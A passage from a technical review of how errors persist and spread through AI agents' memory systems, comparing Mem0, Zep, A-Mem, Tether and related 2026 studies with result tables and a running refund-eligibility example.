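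A wrong value raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supplied the true value, but by only 10 points when another record or picture did. If new records inherited errors as often as these answers did, a wrong date used three times would have an R of about 2 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. A copy of the till record in the customer's file could therefore stop an error from spreading before anyone noticed a conflict.

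The assistant was poor at finding the planted values itself. When it reviewed its wrong answers with no hint that they were wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of them. When it had information that they were wrong, it mostly attributed the errors to the way it had answered, because the record appeared to support the answers.

### Summaries that keep only the conclusion

In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) tested whether a model can recover from an error after a summary has dropped the evidence. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which comes to $46. Kwon told the model that the pens came to $27, so it concluded the total was $55, and several more turns relied on the wrong figure.

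A program then compressed the conversation into a short note. A new session received only this note and a correction that identified the error ("the pens subtotal is wrong") without giving the right figure. Kwon counted a recovery only if the model gave the exact total, so no other model had to judge the answers.

Under the tightest compression, one version of the note kept the $55 and dropped the purchases, and another did the reverse. A third kept the $55 and added neutral text until it was at least as long as the note with the purchases.

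| What the note kept | Llama-3.1-8B recovered | Grok 4.3 recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong total | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong total and neutral text | 0% | 0% |
| Purchases | 99% | 100% |

The padded notes show that length made no difference. A model can calculate the total from the purchases, but not the reverse. A correction that only names the pens therefore gives it nothing to recalculate.

The wrong total was also worse than no memory. Both models declined to answer every time the note was empty, but with the $55 in it, Llama gave a wrong total in 17 percent of cases and Grok in 57 percent.

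If the refund system's summary contains only "eligible", the system can't recheck that result when an employee reports that the purchase date is wrong. If the summary also includes the purchase date, the claim date and the 30-day limit, the system can replace the wrong purchase date, 17 May, with the correct one, 11 May, count 32 days between purchase and claim, and withdraw "eligible".

### Eight steps from one wrong subtotal

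Kwon then let the model build on its own notes. At each step in a chain, Kwon revealed one purchase and asked for the running total. At the first step, Kwon planted a subtotal that was $7 too high. After every step, a program compressed the exchange into a note of at most 200 characters. Only that note carried over to the next step. At the end, Kwon sent a single correction asking for the true total.

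The test compared separate chains of different lengths, with 24 chains of each length for Llama and 16 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number of wrong steps includes the step with the planted subtotal.

| Steps in the chain | Wrong steps, Llama | Wrong steps, Sonnet | Llama recovered from the total | Sonnet recovered from the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 12% | 19% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 17% | 12% |
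| 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8% | 0% |
| 8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 0% | 0% |

Chains without a planted error had no wrong steps at any length, so repeated compression didn't create errors in this task. In the other chains, it preserved the error that Kwon had planted.

In the model above, k is 1 because each total feeds only the next one, and q must be close to 1, so the error hardly faded along the chain. If nine steps in ten had passed it on, even chains that began with the error would have averaged only 5.7 wrong steps out of eight. The error would have spread further if each step had fed several others.

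### Where keeping the source fails

With notes that kept the purchases, both models always recovered in one-step chains. In four-step chains, Llama recovered 75 percent of the time and Sonnet 69 percent. In eight-step chains, neither ever recovered, because eight purchases did not fit in a 200-character note. Larger notes only postpone this problem. In a test with single 600-character notes, 14 purchases fitted, but with 16 the note lost one, and no model recovered the exact total.

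A note that has lost part of its source can also mislead. In all 96 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 added up the remaining purchases and gave the total without warning. When the note recorded how many of the original purchases it had kept, Opus pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 cases, but Llama did so in only 6. A more dependable safeguard is to recalculate the total from the shortened note before storing it and compare it with the total from the full list. In Kwon's tests, this comparison caught all 456 incomplete notes, whichever model would later read them.

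Whoever writes the note also has to know which details matter. Kwon mixed four purchases with items the customer had considered but not bought, then filled the note in order. With eight such items, the note no longer had room for all four purchases, and recovery fell to zero. In another test, Llama wrote the notes under a one-line instruction to keep whatever was needed to recalculate. Recovery ranged from 49 to 88 percent across the arithmetic problems and logic puzzles, depending on the task and the model that read the notes.

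Keeping the blurred photograph of the receipt may not be enough, because rereading it could repeat the mistake. Correcting the date would still take separate evidence, such as the till record.

A correction depends less on the source when it supplies the right answer. Llama and Sonnet always adopted the correct total when Kwon gave it to them, even with the purchases missing. Opus adopted it only 22 percent of the time and otherwise declined to answer.

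### When a model can decline

Kwon tested eight models on the arithmetic problems. When replying in ordinary text, four of them (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, Sonnet and Opus) never gave a wrong total from a note that had lost its source, and declined to answer instead. But when the answer form required a number, every model Kwon tested this way supplied one. Sonnet repeated the old wrong total in all cases, Opus in 85 percent and GPT-5.4 in 72 percent. With an empty memory, no model's forced answer matched that total.

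Kwon found a similar pattern in 12 simulated customer service cases in which a shop's customer wanted to exchange or modify an item. The memory had lost the details of the request, but the model still had to take an action. It could transfer the customer to a human in only one of the two versions.

| Model | Wrong exchange, transfer available | Wrong exchange, no transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 4% |
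| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 79% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96% | Not tested |

A transfer is valid without the missing details, so a model that notices the gap can follow its instructions without guessing. Whether it does so seems to depend more on training than on size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama made the wrong exchange about as often as the 8-billion-parameter version, which made it 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini made it 82 percent of the time, although it had always declined to answer the arithmetic problems, so caution on one task may not carry over to another. The experiment can't show which part of training makes the difference.

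Opus refused at least 75 percent of the time even without the transfer tool. A designer can't count on other models to do the same, so the refund system's payment tool should include an option such as "send to an employee".

### Errors that fade from conversation but stay in memory

In a running total, every later step uses the error, whereas ordinary conversation moves on to other subjects. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted an error at the third turn of simulated conversations and followed it for 12 more turns.

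The researchers distinguished two ways an assistant's wrong answer can spread. It can enter the assistant's memory, and it can influence what the user asks next. For example, a customer who is wrongly told that she is eligible may ask when the money will arrive, a question that assumes she is eligible. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran each conversation in four versions, with the error entering through memory, through the next question, through both or through neither. Another language model played the user.

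The study used two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and OLMo3, and included only conversations in which the error had entered memory (125 for Qwen2.5 and 120 for OLMo3). The effects below are percentage-point differences between the version with both paths and the version with neither.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the ordinary answer, 1 turn later | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| Error in the answer to a direct question, 1 turn later | 94.4 | 76.7 |
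| Error in the ordinary answer, 12 turns later | 4.0 | 6.7 |

Traces of the error stayed in memory after it had stopped appearing in ordinary answers, and direct questions could still bring it back. Someone who monitored only the ordinary answers might conclude too early that the error was gone.

The type of memory also affected how long the error lasted. The error gradually disappeared when the system rewrote one running summary after each turn, but it stayed when the system stored each turn as a separate entry. A running summary may also lose evidence that separate entries would preserve.

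The error generally had a larger and longer-lasting effect through memory than through the conversation history. In a further test with Qwen2.5, the researchers repaired the system shortly before the third turn after the error. Restoring the conversation history reduced the remaining effect on direct questions by 27.5 percent, restoring the memory reduced it by 70.2 percent, and restoring both reduced it by 98.3 percent. An apology in the chat would therefore do much less than repairing the memory. The researchers knew what the error was and when it had entered, but the shop would first have to find every record the error had changed.

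A language model checked whether each answer contained the error. A second model checked the same outputs and found fewer errors overall, but every total effect had the same direction with both models, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact figures.

### Rules learned from mistaken behavior

Some agents draw general lessons from their past tasks and store them as rules. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how the fault in such a rule can persist after the rule is deleted. The faulty rule influences the agent's actions, and the agent stores a record of them. When the agent later derives a new rule from that record, the new rule can contain the same fault, even if the agent never sees the old one again.

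The researchers compared agents that stored such guidance with agents that wrote it for one task and then discarded it. Both kinds of agent recorded what they did and whether it worked. After ten rounds of practice, storing the guidance lowered success on new tasks in all four comparisons. The smallest drop was from 96.0 to 92.7 percent, for Qwen3-Coder-Next in a simulated household. The largest was from 54.7 to 26.7 percent, for Llama-4-Scout in the same household.

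These losses show that stored guidance can do harm, but they don't show that errors led to further errors, because a sound rule can also mislead an agent that applies it to an unsuitable task. To test for this, the researchers marked a rule as suspect if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. They then checked whether rules derived from records influenced by a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves. They were in most of the six settings, by as much as 55 percentage points. The researchers present this as an association, not a cause. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern without any inherited error by making both the old and the new rule look bad.

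A smaller test measured the immediate effect of wrong rules. On 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23 percent of the time with no supplied rules, 40 percent with correct ones and 20 percent with deliberately wrong ones. The three-point drop with wrong rules is about one task.

Checking rules before storing them gave mixed results. Having GPT-5.5 screen new rules raised the success rate of an agent that relied on stored rules from 38.7 to 46.0 percent on online shopping tasks. But adding the screened rules to the design that normally discarded its guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

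The refund system could have this problem if it treated every completed payment as proof of a correct decision. Its log should record that the shop paid, but leave open whether the customer was entitled to the money until someone has checked. If the log instead recorded each payment as correct, deleting the rule about faded receipts would leave the misleading records in place, along with any other rules the agent had derived from them.

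### Errors that pass between agents

When several agents share a file, one false entry can reach all of them at once. If five agents read the customer summary and each writes a record based on it, k is 5, and q must be below 0.2 to keep R below 1. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes such cascades to agents that use one another's outputs as premises and store claims nobody has verified. It adds that repetition makes a claim more persuasive.

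What each agent can see affects how easily it can catch an error. In Kwon's chains, each step received only the previous note. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain in which every agent receives the original prompt and all the earlier outputs. Such an agent can check a claim against the prompt, but it may also see the same error several times. A fraud-screening agent could catch errors more easily if it received the photograph and the till record along with the summary, and if each statement in the summary were labelled with its source.

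### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers plant errors so that they know what is false and when it entered. To test whether the planted errors caused later wrong answers, Jiang and colleagues took 267 cases where an answer had become wrong, corrected only the planted error, and asked again. In 209 of them, the answer became right. Most of the other 58 were chance changes or also occurred in the control.

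But planting an error can't show how often such errors arise. Jiang and colleagues kept only edits that made the altered records yield a wrong or missing answer, and Xiao and colleagues kept only errors that had reached memory. Their figures measure the effects of consequential errors, so they would overstate the damage from an average mistake, which might be trivial or never come up again.

Jiang and colleagues also examined errors that arose naturally in a smaller version of their assistant. By correcting one stage at a time, they traced 394 of its 467 wrong answers to a stage. Faulty records caused 28 percent of these 394 errors, 18 percent from writing records and 10 percent from updating them. Another 34 percent came from retrieval, when the assistant missed the right record or other records distracted it. The rest arose when the assistant produced the answer.

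Kwon's only test of natural errors used ten arithmetic mistakes that Llama had made by itself. As with planted errors, Llama always recovered when the note kept the purchases and never when the note dropped them. But in all ten cases without the purchases, it declined to answer rather than repeat its old total. A planted error may therefore be more likely to produce a confident wrong answer, although ten cases are too few to be sure.

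Natural errors could also be worse because they can repeat across records. Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time, so other records often still held the correct information. But a vision model that misreads faded receipts may write the same wrong date into several records. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such consistent errors are the hardest to find, because checking them against memory reveals no conflict.

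Most of the models in these experiments were small or open-weight. Jiang and colleagues used versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues used Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4. Only Kwon tested leading commercial models, and stronger ones have since appeared. The newer models may decline more often when evidence is missing, and they may write better notes. Under the one-line instruction, Sonnet recovered every time when it read its own arithmetic notes and 88 percent of the time when it read Llama's. But even a much stronger model couldn't calculate an exact total from a note that was missing one of the purchases.

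## What current agents do when an accepted fact is withdrawn

Suppose an employee rejects the photograph of the receipt as too blurred to read. By then, the date of 17 May has led to an eligibility decision, a customer summary and a payment. To deal with all three, the refund system would need to:

- keep a record of the reasons for each conclusion
- find every conclusion that depends on the date
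- mark those conclusions as unsettled until someone has rechecked them
- report that the shop has already paid

Memory products only partly handle the withdrawal of an accepted fact, because their update rules deal mainly with the simpler case in which a newer statement contradicts an older one.

### Mem0, Zep and A-Mem

Mem0 changed its rule in April 2026. Until then, one call to a language model extracted facts from a conversation, and another compared them with the stored memories and chose whether to add, update or delete. An update overwrote the old text, so, as Islam and colleagues note, the store no longer held the value that had applied at an earlier date. The new version only adds. Mem0's *Open Source*, a guide for developers, describes the steps:

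1. Mem0 retrieves ten stored memories related to the conversation.
2. A language model extracts every new fact from the conversation, using those memories to avoid repeats.
3. Mem0 drops exact duplicates and stores the rest.
4. It links memories that mention the same person or thing.

If the till record turned up, Mem0 would store "bought 11 May" next to "bought 17 May" and rely on its search to rank the current fact first. Keeping both facts is useful when the world has changed. In an example from *Platform*, Mem0's guide to its hosted service, a user moves from New York to San Francisco, and Mem0 can still retrieve the right city for either period. The company reports that its score on the LoCoMo benchmark rose from 71.4 to 91.6, but it redesigned its search at the same time, so the higher score doesn't show that adding facts works better than updating them.

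If the employee rejects the photograph without giving a new date, nothing newer ranks above 17 May, and later searches can still return that date. A developer can delete the memory, or Mem0's software can give it an expiry date, but someone first has to work out which memories to change. Mem0 links memories that share a name, but neither guide describes a link from a conclusion to the facts behind it, a status for conclusions that need rechecking, or a list of actions that relied on a memory.

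Mem0 also now gives an agent's own statements the same weight as a user's. This is useful when the agent says it has booked a flight. But if the refund agent tells the customer that she is eligible, Mem0 can store that conclusion as a fact with no sign that it came from a blurred photograph. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited two other agents and found a similar problem. When they stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded 86 to 100 percent of them as confirmed facts.

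Zep keeps more of the history. When new data contradicts an old fact, Zep marks that fact as invalid. It stores each message, document or business record as an episode, and a language model extracts facts and entities, such as people and products, from each episode. According to Zep's *How Graph Creation Works*, the facts stay linked to the episodes they came from, so a developer can look up the episodes behind a fact or the facts taken from an episode.

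The shop could therefore find every fact that Zep took directly from the photograph. According to Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph*, if a developer then deleted the photograph's episode, Zep would also delete those facts unless another episode was associated with them. This resembles Doyle's rule that a conclusion stays IN if it has another valid reason, but an association is weaker than a reason. If the agent had written "you bought the kettle on 17 May" to the customer, that message would also be an episode, and the date could survive the deletion even though the agent knew it only from the photograph. Zep's rule also has no status between keeping a fact and deleting it.

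An older version of Zep's page describes two side effects of deleting an episode. The deletion doesn't rewrite the summaries of entities that also appear in other episodes, so a customer's summary may still contain the deleted information. And if the episode had invalidated a fact, the fact stays invalid. Suppose the till record invalidated 17 May but turned out to belong to another sale. Deleting the record would remove 11 May without restoring 17 May, leaving the system with no purchase date, whereas in Doyle's system 17 May would become IN again.

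Islam and colleagues describe A-Mem as storing notes that a language model links and rewrites over time. Rewriting can update a related note, but a link between two notes on the same subject doesn't show that one was the reason for the other. Once the model has written 17 May into a second note, deleting the first note doesn't remove the date from the second.

With any of these systems, the payment is in the shop's payment records. To trace the withdrawn date to that payment, the shop would have to store a link between the payment and the memories that justified it.

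Consumer assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also remember preferences and past conversations across sessions. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, argue that any such memory has duties to its user, including reliable correction and deletion on request. They note that developers usually test their products only for task performance and efficiency. Their list of duties is broad but doesn't include reporting past actions that relied on a memory the user has since corrected.

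All of these update rules also need a trigger. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that if an outside database changes without a message to the agent, a search will keep returning notes whose premises are no longer true. The correct till record could be in the shop's database for months without affecting the agent's memory.

### How the update rules perform

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested several memory systems on real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rode for. Each system received the old statement and then the new one, and a model used what the system retrieved to answer a question about the current value. In the results below, which cover 150 facts, Qwen2.5-14B answered the questions and made any decisions about what to update.

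| Memory system | Top memory gave the current value | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, searches by similarity | 46% | 57% |
| Mem0, older release that could update | 57% | 72% |
| Mem0, newer release that only adds | 48% | 63% |
| Graphiti, default search | 35% | 59% |
| Graphiti, valid facts ranked first | 83% | 89% |
| LangMem | 77% | 83% |

Graphiti is the open-source library that Zep uses for its memory. It marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks and often returned the outdated facts first. Ranking valid facts first fixed most of these errors without changing what Graphiti stored. Zep's hosted service may search differently, so these figures apply only to the library.

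The older Mem0 release had a different fault. When it updated a memory, it sometimes attached the new statement's identifier but kept the old text. Judged by identifier, 91 percent of its top memories were current, compared with 57 percent when Murshed checked the text, so checking only identifiers would have missed many outdated memories. With another model, GLM-4.6, Mem0 rewrote the text.

A model that improves one system can make another worse. With GLM-4.6, LangMem merged old and new values into short histories, and correct answers fell from 83 to 61 percent. Murshed also rebuilt ERASE, a published method that retrieves the five stored facts closest to a new statement and lets a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. With GLM-4.6, 98 percent of answers were correct. With Qwen2.5-14B, ERASE sometimes deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention, and for 13 percent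 of the facts, no version appeared in the search results. Automatic deletion can therefore remove true facts as well as false ones.

Murshed's test leaves out corrections that say only that an earlier statement was wrong, such as the employee's rejection of the photograph. It also doesn't cover conclusions, which *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested by having an agent store an intermediate answer that later corrections made wrong. In one setting, a model got 3 of 31 final questions right while the outdated answer stayed in memory, and 28 of 31 after the system invalidated it.

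### When the old fact stays beside the new one

A system that only adds facts depends on the model to choose the right one when a search returns two versions. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using 74 questions about invented changes to facts. Each model received four numbered statements and was told that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones. In one condition, the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated fact took the place of one of the unrelated statements.

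| Model | Without the outdated fact | With the outdated fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

All 50 wrong answers were the outdated value, even though the current fact was present and the instruction explained which one to use. Text length was also about the same, so it can't explain the drop.

However, the outdated values often matched what the models had learned in training, so the models may have chosen them because they were familiar rather than because they were older. For example, when one question asked who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, the outdated statement named Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author, and the invented update named Thomas Kyd. The effect could be smaller for a purchase date, because nothing in a model's training would favor 17 May over 11 May.

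Murshed made a similar comparison with real changes. Two search methods returned the same current statement first for all 468 questions, but one had kept the outdated versions and returned them lower in the list. Without dates on the statements, Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3 percent of questions correctly when the outdated versions were absent and 32.7 percent when they were present. The figures for GLM-4.6 were 97.9 and 68.4 percent. The two methods would score the same on the usual measure of a search system, which is whether the right statement comes first.

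When each statement carried its year, Qwen2.5-14B scored 98.3 percent both with and without the outdated versions, and GLM-4.6 scored 97.2 percent without them and 95.7 percent with them. So a memory can sometimes keep old facts safely if it shows the model when each one was true. For the receipt, the memory would also need to record a status, because 17 May and 11 May are both given as the date of the same purchase, and noting when the system learned each date doesn't show which is right.

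### Can memory be worse than no memory?

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after facts had changed, an agent with a memory that only adds entries succeeded 21.0 percent of the time, compared with 30.9 percent for an agent with no memory. The result is narrow because it comes from a simulation in which fixed rules, not a language model, chose the tool for each task. It also covers only the phase after previously working tools had stopped working, and the same memory helped before that change.

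The researchers also give a simple condition for when this happens. Let ξ be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated fact, η the probability that it then follows it, and b the benefit of everything in memory that is still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

ξη > b

If the agent retrieves an outdated fact in 80 percent of tasks and follows it half the time, the outdated fact spoils 40 percent of tasks. The rest of the memory would have to raise success by more than 40 percentage points to make up for it.

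Replacing old records with new ones didn't help in the simulation, where that rule also scored 21.0 percent. The rule stored only successes, so an agent that followed the old record kept failing and had no new record to replace it with. Replacement worked well in another test, which gave the language model DeepSeek-v4-Flash a stream of statements about changing facts. The model answered 89.0 percent of questions correctly with replacement and 58.3 percent when the memory kept everything. That test didn't include an empty memory for comparison.

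TEPA, the system Zhou and colleagues propose, counts how often new evidence has supported a record (s) and contradicted it (f). It estimates the record's reliability as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and stops using the record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if its recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three. The record stays in an archive. In the simulation's changed phase, TEPA succeeded 95.0 percent of the time. The rule suits tools that an agent uses repeatedly, but not a single purchase. One reading of the receipt and one till record make only two observations, so TEPA would keep using 17 May.

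### Does a model correct itself?

The model might catch a mistake even if the memory system doesn't. Yang and Jia (2025) tested this in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They collected wrong answers that each model could recognize as wrong. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet give a different birthplace when asked about her separately. They then showed the model its wrong answer and let it continue writing.

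| Model | Admitted error, questions with two conditions | Admitted error, questions about celebrities' children |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 13% | 2% |

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They treated its score as a measure of what the model believes. On the test questions, the score was more closely related to whether the model would take back its answer than to whether the answer was true. Wrong answers that the model did not take back scored about as high as correct ones.

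When the researchers then pushed the internal activity directly toward "incorrect", the models took back more than 70 percent of all answers. Pushing it toward "correct" reduced that to almost zero. This is good evidence that the internal state helps cause models to take back answers. But pushing it toward "incorrect" wouldn't work as a repair, because the models also took back many correct answers.

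Part of the problem was that the models stopped writing too soon. On the questions with two conditions, Llama ended its reply immediately after the answer 74 percent of the time. When the researchers added the word "is" so that it had to continue, it admitted 57 percent of its errors on those questions. The change made no difference on the questions about celebrities. Similarly, a refund agent might be more likely to find its mistake if a program prompted it to count the days between purchase and claim than if it only reported "eligible". The study tested small, older models on general-knowledge questions, so the rates for current agents could be quite different.

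The models in that study received no sign that anything was wrong. When a user explicitly withdraws a reason, models can make the opposite mistake and give up an answer that other evidence still supports. In the priority test by Park and colleagues, before any extra training, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer 17 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B kept it 91 percent of the time.

Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on these cases by 8.6 percentage points on the priority task, but by only 3.2 points on average across four tasks. Training on examples of the priority task worked much better, and all five models tested then kept the right answer on that task at least 98.8 percent of the time. But the same training raised accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points on average, so the models may have learned the pattern of one task more than a general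 method for reassessing evidence. If the customer's bank statement still shows that she qualifies after the photograph fails, the refund system should not rely on the model alone to keep "eligible".

Links to sources help only if the model follows them. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested models whose memories had such links, but let them check only a few memories. The models frequently relied on an outdated constraint without opening the newer record that had withdrawn it. When rules selected which memories to check, the models' decisions were accurate again.

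### A clean history and an unrepaired world

After withdrawing 17 May, the shop might edit the agent's history to show the correct date and no mistake. This could make things worse, because the money has still left the shop. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such edits on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

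The tasks involved filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, by finding the right value for each slot. The researchers stopped 319 runs after an agent had saved a wrong value, then gave the unfinished task to one of the two models. The wrong value stayed in the plan, and only the history changed:

| History the model received | Upcoming slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error | 50% |
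| Error replaced by a record of saving the correct value | 44% |
| Original, with an uninformative note | 51% |
| Original, with a note giving the error and the correct value | 66% |

The edited record and the helpful note contained the same correct value, so access to the value can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the edited record made the slot look finished, while the note showed it still needed work. The note also came as a message from the user, which might have led the models to give it more weight. And most runs used all 24 steps, so some of the gap may come from work the models had no steps left to finish.

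The researchers ran a second experiment in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then varied both the message it had received and whether the database actually contained the change.

| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| The change failed | 45% of tasks completed | 38% of tasks completed |
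| The change succeeded | 28% of tasks completed | 49% of tasks completed |

The models did better when the message was true, whichever message they received. The same pattern was clear in six of eight models. The false messages were artificial here, since all 72 successful changes in the original AppWorld runs had reached the database. In the planning tasks, however, such conflicts arose on their own. Of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, 393 still contained a wrong value that the agent's own history confirmed as saved.

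If the shop edited its history to show that it had refused the claim on 12 June, a later agent would have no reason to look for a payment. It might offer the customer a partial goodwill refund on top of the full refund she already has. The history should instead show that the system read 17 May, that the shop paid on that basis, that the till record gives 11 May, and whether the shop has recovered the money. The agent could then stop using 17 May as a fact while still knowing that it had led to the payment.

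### Corrections at a user's request in SAMI

Users often notice a mistake before the system detects it. SAMI, a social agent at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reads introductions that students post in an online master's program and suggests classmates with similar interests. Over ten semesters, it served more than 11,000 users, who often asked it to correct what it had stored about them. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) presents a way for SAMI to make these corrections.

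Ordinary software fixes dealt with some of the 32 reported problems. Four types remained, all involving the facts that ChatGPT extracted from posts. It could invent a fact, miss one, or misread one, for example by taking a former home for a current one. In the fourth type, the fact itself changed, as when a student moved from Chicago to Seattle.

When a student asks for a correction, the system:

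1. extracts the details the student wants to change
2. compares the request with written descriptions of SAMI's own tasks to find the one that went wrong, and stops if no task matches well enough
3. retrieves the student's stored facts and original post, and has ChatGPT decide which type of problem it is
4. runs the repair program for that task, which changes the stored facts
5. explains to the student what it changed and why

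If SAMI had mistaken "Seoul" for a student's current location and she objected, it could identify the misunderstanding, change the location to Atlanta and tell her about the change.

Kim and colleagues tested the design on 20 cases built from real student data, five for each type. The system identified the task and the type of problem in 15 cases, changed the stored facts correctly in 18, and gave a correct and complete explanation in all 20. It did all three in 15 cases. Most of the failures came from very short requests, such as "It's ML for Trading". In a preliminary analysis with more detailed requests, it succeeded in all 20 cases.

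The 11,000 users used SAMI without this new feature. The researchers planned to introduce it in spring 2026 in a course with more than 500 students, so their results come only from the constructed cases. The repair steps cover only the student's stored facts and the explanation, and don't include finding the classmates to whom SAMI had already recommended her because it had recorded her as living in Seoul.

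## Methods that carry a retraction to everything derived

Memory products can delete or replace a wrong purchase date, but they mostly leave the conclusions drawn from it in place. In 2026, researchers built several systems that follow a withdrawn fact to everything derived from it, as Doyle's algorithm does. An agent has to identify the links between facts in conversations, logs and documents, and how well these systems work depends heavily on how many links it misses.

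### A revoked key and an old pass

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* introduces Tether, a memory system from October 2026, with the example of an assistant that publishes software. In its first session, the assistant verifies a library, a model the library uses, and the cryptographic key that signed the model. All three pass, and the assistant stores the results to avoid repeating the checks. In session 23, the user mentions a notice that the key is no longer valid. In session 29, the user asks the assistant to publish the library.

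The stored statement that the library passed was true when the assistant wrote it, but it is now out of date. An object passes only while its own check stands and everything it depends on also passes, and the library depends on the key, which no longer passes. The request mentions only the library, and a search for the library returns the old pass but not the notice about the key, because that notice doesn't mention the library.

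A more capable model wouldn't solve this. The assistant sees about ten stored records per request, and if none of them concerns the key, it sees the same ten whether or not the key is still valid, so it can't tell which is true. Unless it checks the key again, it risks either publishing the library when the key has failed or holding it back when the key is valid. Memory was meant to save the assistant from having to repeat that check.

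Tether adds dependency edges, stored links from a conclusion to the things it rests on:

1. When the assistant verifies an object, the language model that writes to memory also lists the exact versions that the result rests on. The text that states them is usually in view at that moment.
2. Before the assistant reads a stored pass, a program follows the edges from it through the whole store, including records that the search didn't return.
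3. If the program reaches a version that failed its check or whose result is unsettled, or one that has a newer version on record, it shows the pass as null.
4. The assistant treats null as "not established" and can check the object again.

A null verdict resembles Doyle's OUT because it withdraws the pass without marking the library as failing. The search uses no language model and typically takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

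Tether recomputes the nulls at every reading and never stores them. When the researchers stored them, the model that wrote later memories changed 53 of them back to passes. The assistant then published 2.0 percent of the objects that had a failure further up the chain, compared with 0.3 percent when Tether recomputed the nulls.

These measurements come from FALLOUT, a program that generates long simulated work histories in software, research and manufacturing. The table covers objects that depended on something that had failed. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna played every role and was told to reuse whatever was already established in memory.

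| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object requested |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Plain facts, with every earlier pass withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| No memory | 0% | 1.00 |

The last column shows the average number of checks over all requests, including those for sound objects. A-Mem and Graphiti did fairly well only because the assistant rechecked nearly everything. Withdrawing every earlier pass was as safe as following the edges, but it took about a third more checks.

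With plain facts, the assistant published 55 percent of the objects one step from the failure and 71 percent of those three or more steps away. Among the outdated passes it judged from memory alone, it published 199 of 318 even when it saw a record of the failure, and 645 of 657 when it saw none.

### Links that arrive in another conversation

In the main test, the user stated what an object depended on in the same message that asked for the check. In a smaller test, some of this information came in a separate session.

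| When the user stated the relation | Edges recorded | Failing objects published |
|---|---|---|
| With the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

Missing edges caused nearly all of the increase. The assistant published 40 of 81 failing objects when the chain of edges had a gap, compared with 1 of 370 when the chain was complete. When the relation came first, the model recorded exactly the edges whose relations it had retrieved from memory. When the relation came afterwards, the model had to add it to an old result that nothing else in the session had changed, and it often stored the relation as a separate fact instead.

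The refund system could lose an edge in the same way. If it records "eligible" on 12 June and an employee explains a week later that the decision was based on the photograph, the system may store the explanation without linking it to the decision.

How well Tether works also depends on the model that writes the records. It published 0.6 percent of the objects with a failure further up the chain when the model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 30 percent when it was the weaker Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. About half of those errors involved a missing edge. In the other half, the model had never recorded the failure, so there was nothing to propagate.

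The researchers also replayed 24 real security advisories about Go libraries. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck, the assistant published none of the affected dependents with Tether, compared with 62 percent with plain facts. When the user mentioned an advisory only in passing, the model usually failed to apply the advisory's version range to the stored results. Tether still caught the dependents, but only because a newer version of each faulty library was already on record. Without the rule that uses newer versions, the assistant published 54 percent of them. The researchers recommend that an agent keep checking everything if its edges are incomplete and even one failing publication would be unacceptable.

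### Withdraw, rebuild, validate, republish

An assistant can repeat a check on a library, but someone has to rewrite a customer summary. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a procedure from May 2026 for records of this kind:

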